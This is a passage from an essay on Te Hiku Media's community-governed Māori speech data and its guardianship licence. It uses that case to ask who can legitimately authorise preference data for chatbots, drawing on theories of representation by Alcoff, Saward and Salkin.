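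In May 2013, elders and other native speakers met at a marae, a traditional meeting place, and passed two resolutions about the station's future. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) describes one as a commitment to nurture the region's own Māori and the other as a decision to use new technology so that it would survive. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told the NZ Herald that going digital was what he "had been mandated to do". The local tribes gave him permission to digitise the station's archive. Keoni Mahelona, the chief technology officer, then visited gatherings of elders to explain how machine learning works and what a speech model might make possible. *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Tanglao, 2025) reports that he won consent for the plan at these gatherings and in the wider community.

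The authority came from people who were organised before the project began, and they gave it for a stated purpose. They can probably also withdraw it. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku's own history (2022), mentions trustees who represent the five iwi, and trustees can normally end a project or replace its managers. Harley reports that Jones also chairs the national assembly of Te Aupōuri, one of the five. This keeps that iwi close to the work, but it means the man who answers for Te Hiku also helps lead one of its owners.

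### Recruiting 2,500 speakers in ten days

Te Hiku needed audio with matching text to train a speech recogniser, but too few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe the archive. Many more could read a Māori sentence aloud, so the team prepared sentences that covered the full range of sounds in the language and asked people to record themselves reading them.

The Northern Advocate reported that an early appeal on Facebook brought 400 users but only an hour of recordings, when Mahelona thought the project needed about 200 hours. The team then held a competition, contacting every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offering $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. The average was 80 recordings per person, but one educator, Te Mihinga Komene,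 made 4,000. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, and its first speech recogniser was 86% accurate.

A competition between clubs would be a poor way to collect preferences, because it rewards whoever produces the most and attracts people who already care about the cause. That does little harm when the task is to read a sentence aloud, but one club with strong opinions about marriage, for example, could fill a preference dataset with those opinions.

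Komene told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had promised it would act as guardian of the recordings, but "you still own your audio". She and others trusted the promise because they knew the station. The mandate from the five iwi explains only part of this consent, since Māori groups elsewhere could also enter the competition. A speaker from another tribe agreed as an individual and was not party to the 2013 resolutions.

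### Guardianship instead of ownership

The promise rests on kaitiakitanga, a Māori principle of guardianship that people often apply to land and water. A guardian looks after something on behalf of others, including ancestors and descendants, and may not treat it as her own property. Te Hiku wrote this principle into a licence. Te Hiku doesn't claim to own the data, and commits to managing them by Māori custom and returning any benefit to the people they came from. Outside organisations can have access only if they respect Māori values, use the data only in ways speakers consented to, and pass benefits back to Māori.

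Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* has a separate version for each tool. Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, keeps recordings on the user's phone unless she chooses to share them. Sharing them makes Te Hiku their guardian and allows it to use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. Papa Reo is an interface that lets other software use Te Hiku's speech models. Te Hiku remains guardian of the interface, while whoever submits data remains guardian of the data. Kukutai (2024), a founder of a Māori data sovereignty network, notes that the terms prohibit using the interface for surveillance, for tracking or to build collections of Māori text and speech. Te Hiku also bars people from using its transcription website, Kaituhi, to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise a company could transcribe Māori audio from anywhere and train a rival system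 on the transcripts.

A speaker still has to take a good deal on trust. Te Hiku calls the licence "living" and can revise it, so she is partly agreeing to terms that haven't been written yet. The Rongo version has no procedure for withdrawing a recording or settling a dispute with the guardian. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that no other organisation had yet used the licence and that it was unclear whether Te Hiku could enforce it. A New Zealand public-sector lab has adopted the licence as its default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

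Organisations that supply data can also set terms for Te Hiku. RNZ, the public broadcaster, shared archive material on condition that nobody rebroadcast or reuse it except as agreed. Individuals who record a few sentences on their phones usually can't negotiate such terms the way an institution with lawyers can, which is one reason to have a collective body negotiate for them.

### Why Te Hiku turned companies away

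Soon after Te Hiku released its recording app, an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team regarded this as "indigenous data theft", according to ITU's *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that technology companies also tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's own data, but Te Hiku refused. Jones objected that those who had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation now wanted to sell it back as a service.

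Te Hiku also declined to release the data free to everyone, though many AI researchers would consider doing so generous. It argued that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open data. A village school can do very little with the 310 hours of Māori speech that a company with thousands of processors can turn into a product.

Refusing did not keep the Māori language out of commercial models. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser. New Straits Times' *AI sparks concern about data sovereignty* (2023) reports that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori from the web, more than four times what the competition had collected. In a post quoted by Willison (2023), the Papa Reo team asked who had given OpenAI access to Indigenous data and the right to build on it. The licence could not prevent this, because it binds only people who get data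 or tools from Te Hiku.

Some Māori disagreed with Te Hiku's position. The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru praised its work, but pointed out that it had a conflict of interest in criticising the translation company Lionbridge, because both wanted to digitise the language. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru argued that te reo does not belong to any person, any iwi or even Māori as a whole. It is an official language that campaigners have fought to get everyone to use. He also called automatic speech recognition and translation of Māori a form of colonisation, whoever does it.

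Taiuru's argument is a good one against anyone who claims to own the language, but Te Hiku doesn't need that claim to control its archive, just as a family can refuse to sell a grandmother's letters without owning English. His argument does limit what Te Hiku can demand of other people. If a Māori speaker from another tribe wants to record her voice for Lionbridge, the five iwi can try to dissuade her, but their mandate gives them no authority over her.

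### Te Hiku and its neighbours in 2025 and 2026

Te Hiku's speech recogniser is now 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026). The Papa Reo project behind it has seven years of government funding from 2020. The project aims to help speakers of other small languages, such as Hawaiian and Samoan, build tools without giving up their data. At a conference in Melbourne in October 2025, Jones proposed a network of small Indigenous-owned computing centres so communities could process their data locally.

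The state still funds much of this work. Besides Papa Reo's grant, the broadcasting agency Te Māngai Pāho has allocated up to $850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news and its part in a national news service. Te Hiku can therefore control its data while depending on a government that could withdraw its funding.

Other groups act as guardians of other Māori data. Tukaki (2026) reported in *#tereo* in July that Google Maps would pronounce Māori place names more accurately after work with Te Taura Whiri, the Māori Language Commission. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the commission as the first guardian of the word list, with a wider group of custodians to follow. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan has held back a synthetic voice and is discussing its guardianship with the three iwi of the speaker, a woman named Katipa. According to the *Maihi Karauna Annual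 Report 2024-25*, the law recognises iwi and Māori in general as guardians of the language, and it created an independent body, Te Mātāwai, to lead the language's revival in partnership with the Crown.

A company that wants "Māori permission" could approach a tribe, a broadcaster, a commission or a statutory body. It could ask one after another until somebody agreed, and then advertise the result as Māori consent. To prevent this, the organisations would need to agree on which of them decides about which data. There is no sign that Google went to the commission because it expected an easier answer.

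### The CARE Principles

Many Indigenous groups have made similar demands. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which are unrelated to the preference dataset called *CARE*. The CARE Principles were a response to the FAIR principles of 2016, which encourage scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but don't require the data to be useful to the people they describe.

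The C in CARE stands for collective benefit, which means that the people the data come from should benefit as a group from their use. Wages for individual annotators wouldn't satisfy this, though a chatbot that served their community well might. The A is for authority to control. Indigenous peoples have rights in data about them, and their own institutions should govern how others use the data. The R is for responsibility. Users of data must build respectful relationships, help communities develop their own skills, and support their languages and worldviews. The E is for ethics, which means that the people affected should help judge what counts as harm, including harm from uses that nobody planned at the start.

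Authority to control is the principle closest to a mandate. It assumes that a people has institutions that can exercise authority, and lets each people decide which institutions those are.

### What a mandate over preference data would involve

No developer appears to have given a community's own institutions this kind of control over preference data, and the nearest attempts are consultations. For STELA, a 2024 project at Google DeepMind, Bergman and colleagues held discussions with groups of women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people in the United States and used what they said to write rules for chatbots. Those participants had more say than crowdworkers who click on answers, but researchers had recruited them and no community had appointed them. Villagers had not elected the civil society organisations behind Samiksha either.

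A full mandate would have to cover more decisions than Te Hiku's does. Suppose X, the invented community with the cash gifts, has an elected council and agrees to work with a developer.

The first decision is which questions to ask. Te Hiku could choose its sentences for their sounds, with little regard for their meaning. With preferences, the choice of question and candidate answers can determine the result in advance, as with the vase and the lamp, so the council would need a say over both. It could exclude funeral rites that X doesn't discuss with strangers, but it could also exclude a question that embarrasses its older members, such as whether a widow may remarry. X's members could at least notice such an exclusion if the council published a list of the topics it had refused and let annotators submit their own questions.

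Somebody must also select the annotators. If the council named them, the data would mostly record the opinions of people the council likes. It could instead authorise a random draw from X's membership roll, so that its mandate covers the procedure while the sample determines the share of people preferring each answer. This works only if the council can't remove people after seeing their answers. For example, if 220 of the 400 people drawn prefer the cash answer and 180 prefer the household object, the cash share is 55%. If the council then removes 50 of those who prefer cash because it considers them badly brought up, the share falls to 49%. With the weak drift penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), the chatbot would then recommend cash 36% of the time instead of 88%.

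Withdrawing data is the hardest part. The developer can delete the records before training, but deleting them afterwards doesn't change the model, because they have already shaped its parameters. The developer would have to retrain it without them. If the developer has published the model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

X could keep more control by training a reward model on its own computers. The developer would send answers to the model and get scores back, much as Papa Reo's users send audio and get text. The council could switch the model off at any time. This arrangement suits reinforcement learning from human feedback but not direct preference optimization, which needs the preference records. The developer could also save the scores and use them to train a copy, so X would need a ban like the one Te Hiku attaches to Kaituhi. A chatbot tuned before the council switched off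 the reward model would keep the effects of that training unless the contract required the developer to retire it.

An annotator might want to withdraw her ratings when the council doesn't. She should be able to, since the ratings are hers, but if everyone who disagreed with the council withdrew, the remaining sample would no longer be representative. The developer would have to report how many annotators had withdrawn.

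### An annotator who never asked to represent anyone

Most annotators do not have the backing of a council. A woman in Santiago might spend an hour rating chatbot answers, consenting only for herself. Two years later, researchers might use her ratings to train a "Chilean" reward model. Philosophers and political theorists have written about people in roughly her position, though not with annotators in mind.

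In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how listeners receive them. She also argued that when privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they often strengthen the hierarchy they want to oppose. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote about the lives of Native women in the first person. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed.

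Alcoff was just as critical of the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves. Some groups will go unheard unless somebody with access speaks for them, as Rigoberta Menchú did for Indigenous communities facing massacre in Guatemala. It is also impossible to speak only for oneself, because what a person says about her own life affects how listeners see others like her. The woman in Santiago tried to do so, but her ratings still became evidence about Chile. If she and every other Chilean had refused to take part, the developer would have used somebody else's ratings, and the chatbot would still have answered Chileans' questions.

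Alcoff recommended that people who want to speak for others examine their motives and position, accept responsibility for what they say, and consider the effects of their words. A crowdworker can't consider the effects of her ratings, because nobody tells her how they will be used. The developer knows, or could find out, so most of Alcoff's questions are better put to the developer.

*The Representative Claim* (2006), by the political theorist Michael Saward, helps to explain what the developer is doing. It treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and that an audience may accept, reject or ignore, and it divides such a claim into five parts.

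| Part of the claim | Meaning | The "Chilean" reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever makes the claim | The developer |
| Subject | Whoever or whatever stands for the group | The raters, and the model trained on them |
| Object | The picture of the group that the claim offers | "Chilean preferences" |
| Referent | The actual people | Everyone in Chile |
| Audience | Those who receive the claim | Researchers and customers |

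A politician who says "I speak for this town" is both the maker and the subject of the claim, while an annotator is only the subject of a claim that someone else makes to an audience she never meets. In his later work, Saward argues that an unelected representative's legitimacy depends on whether the people she is said to represent accept that claim, in conditions that let them judge it freely. By this standard, neither good reviews from AI researchers nor silence from Chileans who have never heard of the model is evidence of legitimacy. The developer could publish, in Spanish, the model's judgments on disputed subjects and ask a random sample of Chileans whether the model represents them.

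But acceptance can't guarantee accuracy. Members of X might accept a chatbot that describes them as more generous than they are. Saward's test is only about whether a claim to represent people is legitimate.

In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin asks what unelected representatives owe to the people they represent. She calls them informal political representatives and includes figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. On her account, an audience can turn someone into a representative by treating her as one, even against her will or without her knowledge. For example, a student becomes one when classmates take her remarks as the view of everyone who shares her ethnicity. The role gives her influence over how the audience treats the group. Because of that influence, she has duties to the group, such as consulting its members, being open with them and tolerating their criticism,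 as well as duties to advance justice for the group in the wider world.

How far these duties apply to an annotator depends on how much influence she has and whether she knows about it. One of 3,000 survey respondents has almost no influence. Each of the three Nigerians in DIASAFETY-CC supplied a third of their country's ratings, which is a lot of influence if a developer uses those ratings. It would be unfair to blame a worker for not consulting her neighbours before a fifteen-minute task, especially if she doesn't know that anyone will treat her answers as Nigeria's. If she does know, it is reasonable to expect her to flag questions on which people at home disagree and to admit when she is guessing. The developer gave her the role of representative, so it should do the consulting or stop presenting her as one.

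### Members whom the recognised body leaves out

A collective mandate would relieve the annotator of much of this burden, but it gives power to whoever runs the collective. Elite capture is as much a danger in a tribal council as in an expert panel, even if either body meets Trask's demand that Hawaiians define themselves.

City dwellers are an obvious group to lose out. According to Te Hiku's history, 84% of the members of its five iwi live outside the Far North. The station reaches them online, but it is harder for them to attend a meeting at a marae near Kaitaia. Urban Māori have fought over representation before, and those disputes show that whether a body counts as "recognised" can depend on which official decides. After the government settled Māori claims to commercial fishing in 1992, urban organisations went to court for a share of the assets on behalf of people with weak ties to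 any tribe. The courts ruled that the assets should go to iwi, meaning traditional tribes. In 1998, however, the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, found that one urban organisation, Te Whānau o Waipareira, exercised Māori authority even though its members didn't descend from a single tribe.

Membership rules can also disadvantage women. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court let stand a tribe's rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but excluded the children of women who did. A developer sampling from that tribe's roll, however carefully, would have missed the excluded children.

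One reply is that a company's own recruitment also excludes people, and they can't vote to change it. This is persuasive only where members can vote their leaders out. A better reply is to limit the council's mandate. The council can decide who may use X's archive and who may advertise a product as approved by X. It shouldn't be able to stop a member from rating answers in her own name, or a researcher from reporting that she disagrees with the council. The developer could also recruit urban members and women separately and publish their results beside the council's, as long as it didn't claim the council had approved them.

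### Cultures with nobody to ask

Most cultures have no equivalent of an iwi. Yoruba speakers have many kings, churches, mosques and associations, but none can grant permission on behalf of all Yoruba speakers. Nobody can grant it for the English, teenagers or people who grew up in Cairo either.

A national government might offer to speak for its people's culture. An elected government has some mandate, but voters chose it to run schools and taxes, and few of them were thinking about how a chatbot should talk to a widow. An unelected government has a weaker claim and may be more eager to make it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values", which would be a poor way to learn what people in China value.

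Developers could choose members of the public at random to form a temporary assembly that sets the questions and reviews the results. Random selection would make it hard for a developer to fill the assembly with friends, but the developer would still convene and pay for it, and the wider group would never have authorised it. Saward would presumably ask whether people outside the assembly accepted its decisions.

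Alternatively, the developer can make a smaller claim. If it trains a reward model on the preferences of 65 people in Chile, it needs their consent and an accurate label for the model. It needs a mandate from Chile only if it wants to say the model represents the country.
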